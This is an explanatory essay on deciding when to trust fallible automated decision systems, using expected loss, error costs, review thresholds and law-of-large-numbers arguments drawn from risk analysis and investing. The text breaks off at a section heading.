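# When to Trust a Fallible Model: Error Frequency, Cost per Error and Expected Loss

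## What does it mean to trust a model that makes errors?

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make one at a time. A spam filter keeps a message out of an inbox, a bank's fraud detector blocks a card payment, and a trading program buys shares and sells them within a minute. Each relies on a model, a procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction (this message is probably spam), and all these models are sometimes wrong. Engineers, investors and decision theorists have had to work out when a fallible procedure is good enough to act on. They mostly begin by asking how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

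The word "trust" can mean an attitude or an act. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, review research on the attitude, which ranges from flat opposition to "loafing", a complacent reliance on the machine. The act is *delegation*, which means letting a system's decision take effect without a person approving it first. A doctor who reads a model's risk score and then makes up her own mind has only consulted the model. A mail provider delegates when its filter bins messages that nobody looks at. In what follows, trusting a model means being willing to delegate to it.

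Whether that is wise depends first on the *error rate*, the share of decisions that turn out wrong, and on the *cost per error*, the loss caused by one wrong decision, in money or another stated unit. *Expected loss* combines them. For each possible error, multiply its probability by its cost, then add up the results:

expected loss per decision = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Summing the expected loss over each kind of error matters because one system usually makes several kinds, with very different costs. Suppose a spam filter lets junk through in 2% of its decisions, at a cost of one cent in wasted attention, and discards a genuine message in 0.1% of them, at a cost of $5. Its error rate is 2.1%. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $0.01 + 0.001 × $5, or about half a cent per message, nearly all of it from the rarer error. If the operator loosens the filter so that it lets junk through 5% of the time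 but discards genuine messages only 0.02% of the time, the error rate more than doubles, but the expected loss falls to $0.0015 per message, less than a third of what it was, so most people would prefer the looser filter.

### Dhar's map

Vasant Dhar's *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016) maps decisions by error frequency and cost per error. Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, had by then spent some 25 years building prediction systems for finance, healthcare, education and sports. He complained that nobody had a framework for choosing which decisions people should give to algorithms and which they should keep.

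His horizontal axis is predictability, or how much better than random the best current systems can be expected to perform. A coin toss is at the far left. Long-term investing is close to it, because long-term investors typically do no better than chance, and short-term and high-frequency trading (rapid buying and selling, many times a day) are only slightly further right. Credit card fraud and spam are more predictable, though the systems that detect them still produce many false alarms and misses. Driverless cars are at the far right because the physics of driving is well understood.

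Dhar argues that the consequences of a mistake matter at least as much as the accuracy of the prediction, perhaps more, so predictability alone shouldn't decide which problems to automate. He added a vertical axis for cost per error and drew an upward-sloping line across the chart, the *automation frontier*. Problems below the line suit machines, while those above it need people. The line slopes upward because the higher the cost of an error, the more predictable a problem must be before it makes sense to delegate it to a machine.

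High-frequency trading falls below the frontier, even though it is barely predictable, because each error costs little compared with the benefit of fast, reliable decisions on a huge scale. Firms had already automated most of it. Years later Dhar told Gerry Baker, host of the *Wall Street Journal* podcast *Free Expression*, that he had trusted his own money to programs that were right on only 51 or 52% of trades. Each wrong trade lost him a little, and because his bets were diversified, he could afford to be wrong nearly half the time.

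Spam filtering has more signal, and its errors do little harm. Spammers actively try to fool the filter, but its designers tune it to spare legitimate mail, and the junk that gets through is mostly harmless. Diabetes prediction falls on the human side of the line. A missed case can lead to the loss of a limb, a false alarm means unnecessary tests or drugs, and in 2016 the best systems still made too many errors of both kinds to replace doctors. The driverless car is harder to place because it ranks high on both predictability and cost per error. Dhar thought that machines could learn to drive much more safely than people do on average, but a single mistake can kill, and he wrote that the car might still cross to the machines' side of the line.

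Sorting these four by predictability alone would get the history backwards, since the least predictable of them was among the first that firms automated.

A problem's position on the chart can also change. More data and better algorithms push a problem to the right, as Dhar expected genomic data to do for diabetes. Heavier regulation moves a problem up by raising the cost per error, and lighter liability moves it down. For cars, Dhar imagined that laws limiting liability would lead to an insurance market and then to a lower cost per error. Public attitudes matter too. An armed drone that bombs a hospital has made a terrible error, but Dhar judged that people tolerate more error in war than on a suburban street, and that drones spare pilots serious danger. A problem's height on the chart therefore depends partly on whose costs are counted. For example, a law that limits a carmaker's liability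 lowers the carmaker's cost per error without reducing the harm to a pedestrian.

In a 2018 talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, Dhar redrew the map as a "trust matrix" of how often machines make mistakes and what those mistakes cost. His 2025 book *Thinking with Machines* calls it a "trust heatmap" and again plots predictability, from pure chance to certainty, against the cost of a mistake, from none to very high. The newsletter Acronym, in *BTS: When is it safe to trust AI?*, explains the idea as a trade-off in which anyone who trusts an algorithm has decided either that errors are unlikely enough to make their cost tolerable or that they cost little enough to make a higher error rate acceptable. The frontier from 2016 remains, as does the driverless car's uneasy position near it, although Dhar says in the book that 2025 may prove to be an inflection point for AI in transport.

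The restatement in terms of errors is an improvement because predictability is different from error rate. The NYU Center for Data Science, in an account of the original article, treats the horizontal axis as how often things go wrong. But if one patient in ten has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is wrong in only 10% of cases and has no predictive power. Calculating a loss requires knowing how often each kind of error occurs.

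Some evidence suggests that people already behave roughly in line with the map. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a paper on generative AI in firms, draws on usage data from Handa and colleagues in which adoption peaks in skilled work such as software development and drops sharply in the best-paid, highest-liability occupations, including physicians. The paper interprets this as a sign that organisations delegate only where the cost per error stays acceptable, and calls the evidence suggestive. That seems about right, because the data record use rather than delegation, and a physician's work differs from a programmer's in many ways besides the cost per error.

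### Two systems with the same expected loss

Dhar gave no formula for his frontier, but a simple candidate is a limit on expected loss. If a firm will accept an average loss of $1 per decision, a system with error rate p qualifies if one error costs no more than $1/p. That allows $100 per error at 99% accuracy, $1,000 at 99.9% and $1 million at 99.9999%. The allowable cost per error rises more and more steeply with accuracy, much like the curved frontier that Dhar offered as a stricter alternative to a straight one.

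If system A errs once in 100 decisions and each error costs $100, while system B errs once in a million and each error costs $1 million, both lose an average of $1 per decision. A rule based only on expected loss would therefore rate them equally.

Suppose each system makes 10,000 decisions, and assume for now that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. A will make about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 errors. Its total loss will therefore be about $10,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,000. To lose $20,000, A would have to make about 200 errors, which is ten standard deviations above the average and practically impossible.

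B's average total loss is also $10,000, but its actual total is never that amount. The chance that it makes no errors in 10,000 decisions, and so loses nothing, is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases it almost always loses $1 million. It can lose more, but the chance of two or more errors over the 10,000 decisions is only about 1 in 20,000.

A firm with $500,000 can budget for System A's errors as a running expense. System B will almost certainly appear to cost nothing while the firm observes it, but it carries a 1% chance of *ruin*, a loss after which the decision-maker cannot continue. After a good year, the firm's accounts would make B look like the better system, even though 10,000 decisions without an error would be nearly as likely if B's true error rate were ten times higher.

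B is not the worse system for everyone. Over 100 million decisions, it would make about 100 errors and lose about $100 million, give or take $10 million, which is the same proportional spread that A shows after 10,000 decisions. An organisation that makes that many decisions, and can absorb a hundred losses of a million dollars each, may fairly treat B's errors as a running expense too, because it can survive long enough for the average to be a good guide to its losses.

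### Risk as a curve

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) was written with nuclear power in mind, amid public arguments over how risky reactors were. It proposes that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Answering them for one scenario gives a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. Ordering the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, produces a *risk curve*, which gives the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

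"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls the common definition of risk as probability times consequence misleading, and prefers probability *and* consequence. For a single scenario, multiplying the two makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance, though the paper considers them clearly different. For many scenarios, the product becomes the mean of the risk curve, and the paper argues that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

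Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of losing at least $5,000 is almost certain with System A and about 1% with System B. The chance of losing at least $100,000 is practically zero with A and still about 1% with B. The curves showing the chance of losing at least a given amount therefore cross, so neither system is riskier at every level of loss. Kaplan and Garrick show how to rank such risks by assigning a degree of badness to each level of loss and averaging, but they warn that averaging discards a great deal of information.

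They thought a single curve was not enough, because the frequencies are themselves uncertain. The full picture is a family of curves that shows how confident the analyst is in each. They also added a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. The analyst can estimate its probability like any other, using the evidence that nothing in the category has happened so far. Dhar had a similar worry about what he called edge cases, situations that a machine meets for the first time, where the outcome could be much worse than usual. But his map shows each problem as a single point, which cannot also represent a second kind of error that is rarer and far worse.

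The product of probability and severity is still used because it is easy to calculate, and losses in euros per year can be added up and compared. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, presents it before moving on to Kaplan and Garrick's more general version. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in its guide to the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition gives no rule for combining the two, so the result need not be a product. This hardly matters when the possible harm is small. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, the German regulator's guidance, lists email spam filters among the applications that present no particular risk, which agrees with Dhar. The lack of a rule matters more where the harm has no obvious price. KIT's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational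 Concept* points out that the definition suggests quantities, yet the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement.

Expected loss is nearly enough in one setting, the *small-cost regime*. A *loss bound* is the most that can be lost, either on one decision or on all the decisions made before somebody can stop the system. In a small-cost regime, both bounds are small relative to what the decision-maker can afford to lose. Suppose the firm with $500,000 runs system A and checks the results after every 100 decisions. It can lose at most $100 on one decision and $10,000 on a batch, even if every decision in the batch is wrong, and it can easily survive that. With B, checking more often wouldn't help, because the first error already costs twice what the firm owns.

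Even if a model's errors are tolerable, delegating to it may not be the right choice. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses even a small risk if another option brings the same benefit with less risk. For most of the decisions on Dhar's map, the other option is a person, who also makes errors.

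## When does an automated decision cost less than a human one?

A nurse or a computer can watch a ward's heart monitors, and either will make two kinds of error. A *miss* leaves a real failure unnoticed, and a *false alarm* reports a failure that isn't there. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed giving the job to whichever has the lower expected loss. Calculating that loss requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs of the two errors, and the *prior probability of failure*, which is the share of cases in which something really is wrong.

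Let f be the prior probability of failure, m the miss rate among real failures, and a the false-alarm rate among cases where nothing is wrong. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, then

expected loss per case = f·m·M + (1 − f)·a·A

The formula needs no separate term for the benefit of catching a failure, because M can include it. Write m₁ and a₁ for the machine's rates and m₂ and a₂ for the human's. The choice is hard when one is better on misses and the other on false alarms. If the machine misses less but raises more false alarms, its expected loss is lower when

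M > A × (1 − f)/f × (a₁ − a₂)/(m₂ − m₁)

Suppose that failures occur in 1% of cases. The machine misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without a failure, while the human misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If a false alarm costs 10, the machine costs less than the human only if a miss costs more than 495 (10 × 99 × 0.04/0.08).

| Cost of a miss | Machine's expected loss per case | Human's expected loss per case |
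|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.515 | 0.199 |
| 495 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 1,000 | 0.695 | 1.099 |

The machine is wrong in 4.97% of all cases and the human in 1.09%. A manager who compared only error rates would keep the human regardless of the cost of a miss. At 1,000 per miss, that choice would make the expected loss more than 50% higher than with the machine.

The break-even cost of a miss depends heavily on how common failures are. If they occur in 10% of cases, the machine is cheaper once a miss costs more than 45, but if they occur in 0.1%, a miss has to cost more than 4,995. A hospital that moves a detector from a specialist ward to a screening programme for healthy people may find that the detector no longer costs less than human decisions, even if its miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, because it will raise false alarms about many more healthy people. Applying the criterion requires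 both the machine's error rates and the human's, and a firm may never have measured the human's.

### Where to set the threshold

The machine's 2% and 5% can be changed. Most detectors calculate a probability that something is wrong and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms.

The best threshold follows from the two costs. If the probability of failure in a particular case is p, staying silent has an expected loss of p·M and raising an alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p)·A. An alarm is cheaper when

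p > A/(A + M)

This is a special case of a rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers any number of categories. Under that rule, the best prediction is the category with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities for that case. If a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or just under 1%, so the detector should raise an alarm even when the chance that nothing is wrong is 98%. The spam filter described earlier needs a high threshold instead, because discarding a genuine message costs $5 and letting junk through costs one cent. It should discard a message only if the probability of spam is above 5/5.01, or 99.8%. A threshold of 50% gives the fewest errors, but the lowest expected loss only when both errors cost the same.

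A fair comparison therefore compares the human with the machine at its best threshold. If a miss costs 100, that threshold should be about 9%, and a machine that raises false alarms in 5% of healthy cases is probably using a lower one. Suppose a higher threshold would cut its false alarms to 1% and raise its misses to 8%. The machine would then raise as many false alarms as the human but miss fewer cases, so it would be cheaper whatever a miss cost, even at 100 per miss, where it looked like the worse choice in the table.

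All this assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that among cases to which the detector gives a 9% chance of failure, about 9% are failures. If only 2% are, alarms based on the formula's threshold will cost more than they save.

### Leaving a case undecided

A machine doesn't have to decide every case. It can abstain, or refer the case to someone else. C. K. Chow analysed this option for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a referral costs c and always leads to the right decision. It is cheaper than silence when c < p·M, and cheaper than an alarm when c < (1 − p)·A. The machine should therefore refer a case when

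c/M < p < 1 − c/A

If a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm 10 and a referral to a person 2, the machine should raise no alarm when the probability of a real problem is below 0.2%, raise one when it is above 80%, and refer the cases in between. If a referral costs 10, as much as a false alarm, referral never has the lowest expected cost, so the machine should decide every case itself.

Reviewers often have time for only a fixed number of cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that, to get as many decisions right as possible, they should review the cases with probabilities closest to 50%, however the scores are distributed. This holds when both errors cost the same. When the costs differ, review reduces expected loss most for cases with the highest expected loss, which lie around A/(A + M). For the detector with a threshold of 1%, reviewers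 should therefore focus on cases near 1%, and a case at 50% should trigger an alarm without review unless they have time to spare.

People also refer cases to machines. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a person who decides whether to handle a case herself or delegate it to an algorithm, based on what she can see of the case. In one example, travellers never let booking software arrange business trips, because the right choice depends on company rules that the software doesn't have. Its designer should then stop training it on business trips and improve its personal bookings, even if its accuracy over all trips falls. They prove that the person and algorithm together can do arbitrarily better with the best algorithm for delegation than with the algorithm that performs best alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion should therefore use the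 error rates on the cases that people hand over, which can differ a good deal from the rates on a general test.

The threshold rule also appears in a proposal for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these models confidently state falsehoods partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

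They propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the probability of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q > t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses one point, at 0.75 it loses three (the paper prints two, a slip), and at 0.9 it loses nine. The rule is Elkan's with different labels. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), needless silence costs the one point that a correct answer would have earned, and dividing the first cost by the sum of both gives t.

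Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm differs between uses and users. They accept thresholds that may be arbitrary, as long as the instructions state them. A firm that delegates decisions to a model, however, can often estimate what errors would cost it.

Scoring of this kind rewards a model for abstaining at the right time, but the model also needs some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring, which is a rescaled version of the same rule. The probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer give some indication. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested how well the average log-probability of those words separated right answers from wrong ones,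 and found an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than a coin toss. In these results, the wrong answer scored higher in about 14% to 27% of pairs. Even a good ranking does not guarantee calibrated scores, so anyone who wants to apply a 90% threshold still has to find out which scores correspond to a 90% chance of being right.

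### What human review costs

Chow's rule, as given above, assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads fields from financial documents, drops that assumption. Let q be the probability that the software has read a field correctly, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the field immediately has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper when

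q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a human review costs $2 and leaves 3% of fields wrong. If an error in a field would cost $100, the firm should review that field when the software's confidence is below 95%. The cut-off falls to 87% if an error would cost $20, and if it would cost only $2, the firm should never review the field. Using one cut-off for the whole document would therefore waste money reviewing some fields and let through expensive errors in others.

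As the loss from an error grows, the cut-off rises toward 1 − r, or 97% here, but never exceeds it. If the software is 98% likely to be right about a field, having this reviewer check it increases the expected loss, even when an error would cost a million dollars. High stakes justify paying for a review only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases in question. According to the paper, reviewers also differ in skill, cases wait in queues, and a review can introduce new errors.

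A modest fall in reviewers' accuracy can sharply increase the share of cases sent to them. *READY or Not* (2026) examined 496 policies for deciding which cases an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) should send to a person. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the policies met the reliability standard only by sending every case to a person. No policy that left the agent any cases got above 77.5% reliability. These success rates are assumptions, so the figures show how sensitive the results are to reviewers' accuracy but don't measure how accurate real reviewers are.

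*Counting the Bandages* (2026) did measure a reviewer's behaviour, but the reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking drafts by other AI systems. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing when the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more as the error rate rose, but in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where skipping the check meant an expected loss of 30 minutes, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. Checking only some of the lines would have been better in theory, though the difference in this task was small.

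The same paper compared a cheaper model's drafts plus review with the stronger model working alone. Neither arrangement let an error through in 20 packets of work, but drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Twenty packets are too few to show that the two are equally safe, but the cost difference shows why a firm should compare the price of review with the price of a better model, since both can reduce the same loss. The paper draws no conclusions about human reviewers.

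### Errors that spread before anyone looks

Review works by stopping an error before it does harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give this its own term in the expected loss:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle factor, propagation, is the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone stops it. It depends on the level of automation. If a bank runs one credit model in two branches with the same P(failure), it can suffer far more harm in the branch where nobody checks the approvals.

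In the paper's example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures take effect, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. With human review, only 15% take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225. Review would therefore be worth up to $1,050 per application, and its assumed cost is $100. At that cost, it would pay for itself if it stopped only 7 more of every 100 failures than automation does.

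The decomposition follows from probability theory, assuming that only failures cause harm and that the level of automation doesn't change how often the model fails. The second assumption may be wrong if a firm tests a system more carefully because nobody will be watching it. All the numbers in the lending example are invented, and Srivastava and Sah leave estimation to future work.

They also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and an assumed propagation of 0.9, and conclude that the update had a 98% chance of failing. That inference doesn't work because the formula gives an average loss over all such updates, including those that went smoothly. The $440 million is the loss from a single failure, which can't show how likely failure was.

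Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a model in which unreviewed errors make one another worse. They imagine a purchasing agent that reads a doctored web page, concludes that only one supplier has stock, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order. If s is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one, the expected cost per action is

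T(s) = c(1 − s) + h·s·(1 + βs)

where β measures how strongly errors propagate. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If β is positive, partial review can be cheapest. Setting the slope of T to zero gives

s = (c − h)/(2βh)

When β is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the review cost, the best share of decisions to leave unreviewed is 78%. That share falls to 8% when the harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero once the harm exceeds the review cost. When the harm is below a quarter of the review cost, the formula gives a share greater than 1, so the cheapest policy is no review at all. The book's formula therefore doesn't support its suggestion that full autonomy is never the cheapest policy when errors propagate.

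Finding the exact optimum may not matter much. In the 30% case, reviewing everything costs 1.00 (in units of the review cost), reviewing nothing costs 0.75, and the best mixture costs 0.73. The model also treats all actions alike, as if the firm chose which to review at random. A firm that reviews the actions with the highest expected loss first can gain from partial review even if β is zero, because the actions it skips have the lowest expected loss. Darapaneni and colleagues present their equation as a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters for any real system. The equation supports the claim that the right amount of review depends on harm, review cost and propagation, but a firm can't use it to calculate that amount until somebody estimates the parameters.

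### When the costs are wrong

Every rule so far assumes that the costs are known. In the opening example, suppose the true cost of a miss is 1,000. A firm that overestimates the machine's miss rate as 4% instead of 2% will calculate a break-even cost of 660 and still correctly choose the machine. If the firm instead gets all the rates right but believes a miss costs 400, it will choose the human, and its expected loss will be 58% higher than if it had chosen the machine.

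In *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, Bontempi (2023) argues that machine-learning researchers have worked very hard on estimating probabilities but very little on estimating costs. He analysed a choice between two actions, such as blocking a card payment or letting it through, and added random error to the estimated probability, the estimated costs, or both. When the error led to the wrong action, he recorded the extra expected loss. Errors in the costs often increased the loss more than errors in the probability, and in some configurations they raised it to about three times the lowest achievable loss. Simulations with less convenient assumptions gave similar results. He explains that a probability must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how wrong an estimate can be, while a cost has no upper limit.

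The size of the effect depends on how he set up the comparison. He gave both kinds of estimate the same standard error, but the costs were only 0.3 and 0.5, so an error of 0.2 is a large fraction of either. If he had expressed the same costs as 30 and 50, that error would have been trivial. The result therefore shows that mistakes about cost can matter more, not that they usually do. It is still a fair warning to a firm that has measured its model's accuracy precisely but only guessed what an error costs. The costs may also differ from case to case, as a missed fraud of $20 differs from one of $20,000. An abstract that Elkan (2001) posted under *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* makes this point and concludes that a system has to learn to estimate both the costs and the probabilities.

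### Why people reject the better forecaster

People don't always choose the option with the lower expected loss, even when they can see which it is. In nine experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* summarises, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti of the University of Chicago found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. A small error in an otherwise perfect forecast bothers them more than the same amount of error added to a bad one. People therefore favour whichever forecaster seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it does worse on average.

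People can prefer a human expert to an algorithm even when the expert's average error is larger. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4 units, while an expert is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. The average error is 4 for the algorithm and 4.5 for the expert. If people's displeasure equals the square root of the error, it averages 2 for the algorithm and 1.5 for the expert, so they choose the expert.

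Whether preferring the expert is a mistake depends on how the loss varies with the error. If the loss is proportional to the error, the algorithm has the lower expected loss. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the algorithm's expected loss is much lower, at 16 compared with 40.5 for the expert. But in a contest where only an exact answer wins a prize, the expert is the right choice, and people with the preference that Dietvorst and Bharti describe would choose well.

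In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, people were less likely to choose the best forecaster when the outcomes were partly random than when an equation determined them. A person who expects some forecasts to be nearly perfect has less reason to gamble on a human. They conclude that better technology won't remove resistance to algorithms in fields such as investing and medicine, because some of the uncertainty there can't be eliminated and even the best possible algorithm will often be visibly wrong.

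## Why can a model that is often wrong still pay?

Dhar's trading programs were right on only 51 or 52% of their trades, so anyone who watched a few dozen trades would have struggled to distinguish their results from coin flips. Such a program can still make money. Suppose a model makes independent decisions and is right on 52% of them, gaining one unit when it is right and losing one when it is wrong. Its average gain is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 units per decision. This is its *edge*, the average gain per unit staked, after costs (zero for now).

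The result of one decision has a standard deviation of almost exactly one unit, 25 times the average gain of 0.04 units, so that result depends almost entirely on luck. Over n decisions, the average total gain is 0.04n units, but the standard deviation of the total is only about √n units because wins and losses partly cancel.

| Decisions | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a net loss |
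|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 0.003% |

After 100 decisions, the chance of a net loss is still about one in three. After 10,000 decisions, the expected total gain is four standard deviations above zero. Under the normal approximation, which treats the total as bell-curved, the chance of a net loss is about 3 in 100,000, even though the model will have been wrong about 4,800 times.

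This is an example of the *law of large numbers*. As the number of independent decisions grows, the average gain per decision becomes more likely to lie within any chosen margin of its expected value. The law applies to the average, not the total. In two million tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will be very close to half, but the chance of exactly a million heads is about 1 in 1,800, and the count typically misses by several hundred. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson complained that people think a million heads is almost sure. The 52% model's total also becomes less predictable in units, since its standard deviation grows from 10 to 100 between the second and fourth rows of the table. The model becomes dependable because its average total grows faster than that standard deviation.

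An investor who made ten such decisions a year would take a decade to make 100, and even then would have nearly a one-in-three chance of being behind. A fast trading program can make 10,000 decisions in a day. Dhar pointed out in NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015) that such trading also gives machines a lot of data to learn from.

Frequent trading also multiplies costs. If each decision costs 0.04 units in fees, a right decision gains 0.96 and a wrong one loses 1.04, so the average is 0.52 × 0.96 − 0.48 × 1.04, which is zero. The model is right as often as before, but making more decisions no longer raises the expected profit. With a fee of 0.05, it loses 0.01 per decision on average, and more decisions make a net loss more likely. The chance of a net loss is about 84% after 10,000 decisions and practically 100% after a million. A fee of 0.02 would leave half the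 average gain, and the model would need four times as many decisions to be as likely to end in profit as it would be without fees.

The trading firm Virtu shows what a small edge can do over many trades. In a Bloomberg article, its chief executive, Doug Cifu, attributed its steady profits to the law of large numbers and its millions of daily trades. Virtu tries to earn the spread (the small gap between buying and selling prices) rather than bet on the market's direction. It reported one losing day in 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013, according to a passage from its share-offering prospectus that the user kbit posted on a trading forum. If Virtu had made a million independent, even-stake trades a day with no costs, a hit rate of about 50.16% would have been enough to produce that record. Real trades are neither fully independent nor equal in size, and Virtu credited its real-time risk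 management and technology in the prospectus, so the size of its edge can't be worked out from the record alone.

### Why the losses must be bounded

The bell curve is only an approximation, and it can be poor at the extremes, which is where a figure like 3 in 100,000 comes from. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 avoids it. If the decisions are independent, each gain lies between a and b, and the average gain μ is positive, then

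P(total gain ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−2nμ²/(b − a)²)

For the 52% model, b − a is 2 and μ is 0.04. After 10,000 decisions the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 3 in 10,000. This is ten times the normal approximation because the bound has to hold for every pattern of gains and losses within the same range. After 100 decisions the bound is 92%, which is too high to be of much use.

To prove the bound, let T be the total gain and s any positive number. Whenever T is zero or less, e^(−sT) is at least 1, so the chance that T is zero or less can't exceed the average value of e^(−sT). Because the gains are independent, this average is a product of n factors, one for each decision. Hoeffding showed that if a gain lies between a and b, its factor is at most exp(−sμ + s²(b − a)²/8). Setting s to 4μ/(b − a)² minimizes the product of these upper limits and gives the bound.

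The third step needs a limit on losses because a rare but enormous loss can dominate the average of e^(−sT). Consider a model that gains 0.05 units on 99.999% of its decisions and loses 1,000 units on the other one in 100,000. It also has an edge of 0.04, yet over 10,000 decisions it has about a 9.5% chance of taking the large loss and finishing behind. That is about 3,000 times the risk for the model that is wrong on 48% of its decisions. Hoeffding's bound on this risk is practically 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The formula squares the range of possible results from one decision, so a range ten times as wide requires a hundred times as many decisions for the same guarantee.

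### Skill and the number of bets

Investment managers know this arithmetic as the *fundamental law of active management*, which Richard Grinold published in 1989:

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

*The Future of Investment Management* (Kahn, 2018) measures skill by the *information coefficient*, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and defines *breadth* as the number of independent bets a year. The *information ratio* is the expected return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. A later version of the framework adds a third factor to skill and breadth, which measures how fully the manager can put forecasts into practice.

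For the even-stake model, the correlation is 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04. Its information ratio is the number of standard deviations by which its average yearly total exceeds zero. This ratio is 0.4 with 100 bets a year and 4 with 10,000.

Share prices move by varying amounts, so the conversion from skill to hit rate is a little different. Kahn calls a coefficient of 0.05 good and 0.10 great, which correspond to forecasting the right direction 51.6% and 53.2% of the time. A manager in the top quarter has an information ratio of about 0.5 before expenses. With a coefficient of 0.05, a manager needs 100 independent bets a year to reach that ratio and 400 to reach a ratio of 1.

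Counting independent bets is harder than counting trades. In one of Kahn's examples, a manager follows 300 stocks and receives new information on 12 of them each week. Her breadth, the number of independent bets she makes in a year, is 12 × 52, or 624. It is not 300 × 52, or 15,600, because most of those positions only repeat an old forecast.

A model can be wrong on most of its decisions and still make money if its average win is large enough relative to its average loss. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) compares managers who make 50 bets a year. A manager who is right 30% of the time, with an average win 2.6 times the average loss, has about the same information ratio as one who is right 80% of the time, with an average win only 0.3 times the average loss.

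Both works illustrate the law with roulette. Kahn imagines that players bet $2.5 million at an American wheel, where the casino wins an even-money bet 52.6% of the time. If they bet it all on one spin, the casino's expected gain is about $130,000, with a standard deviation of almost $2.5 million. If they spread it over 100,000 spins of $25, the expected gain is the same, but the standard deviation falls to about $7,900. Mauboussin and Callahan compare a single $1 bet with a million $1 bets.

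In both examples, the information ratio rises with the square root of the number of bets, since it depends on the odds and the number of bets but not on the size of each bet. But the most the casino can lose stays at $2.5 million in Kahn's example and rises from $1 to $1 million in the other. Samuelson's 1963 article is about this difference.

### Samuelson's colleague

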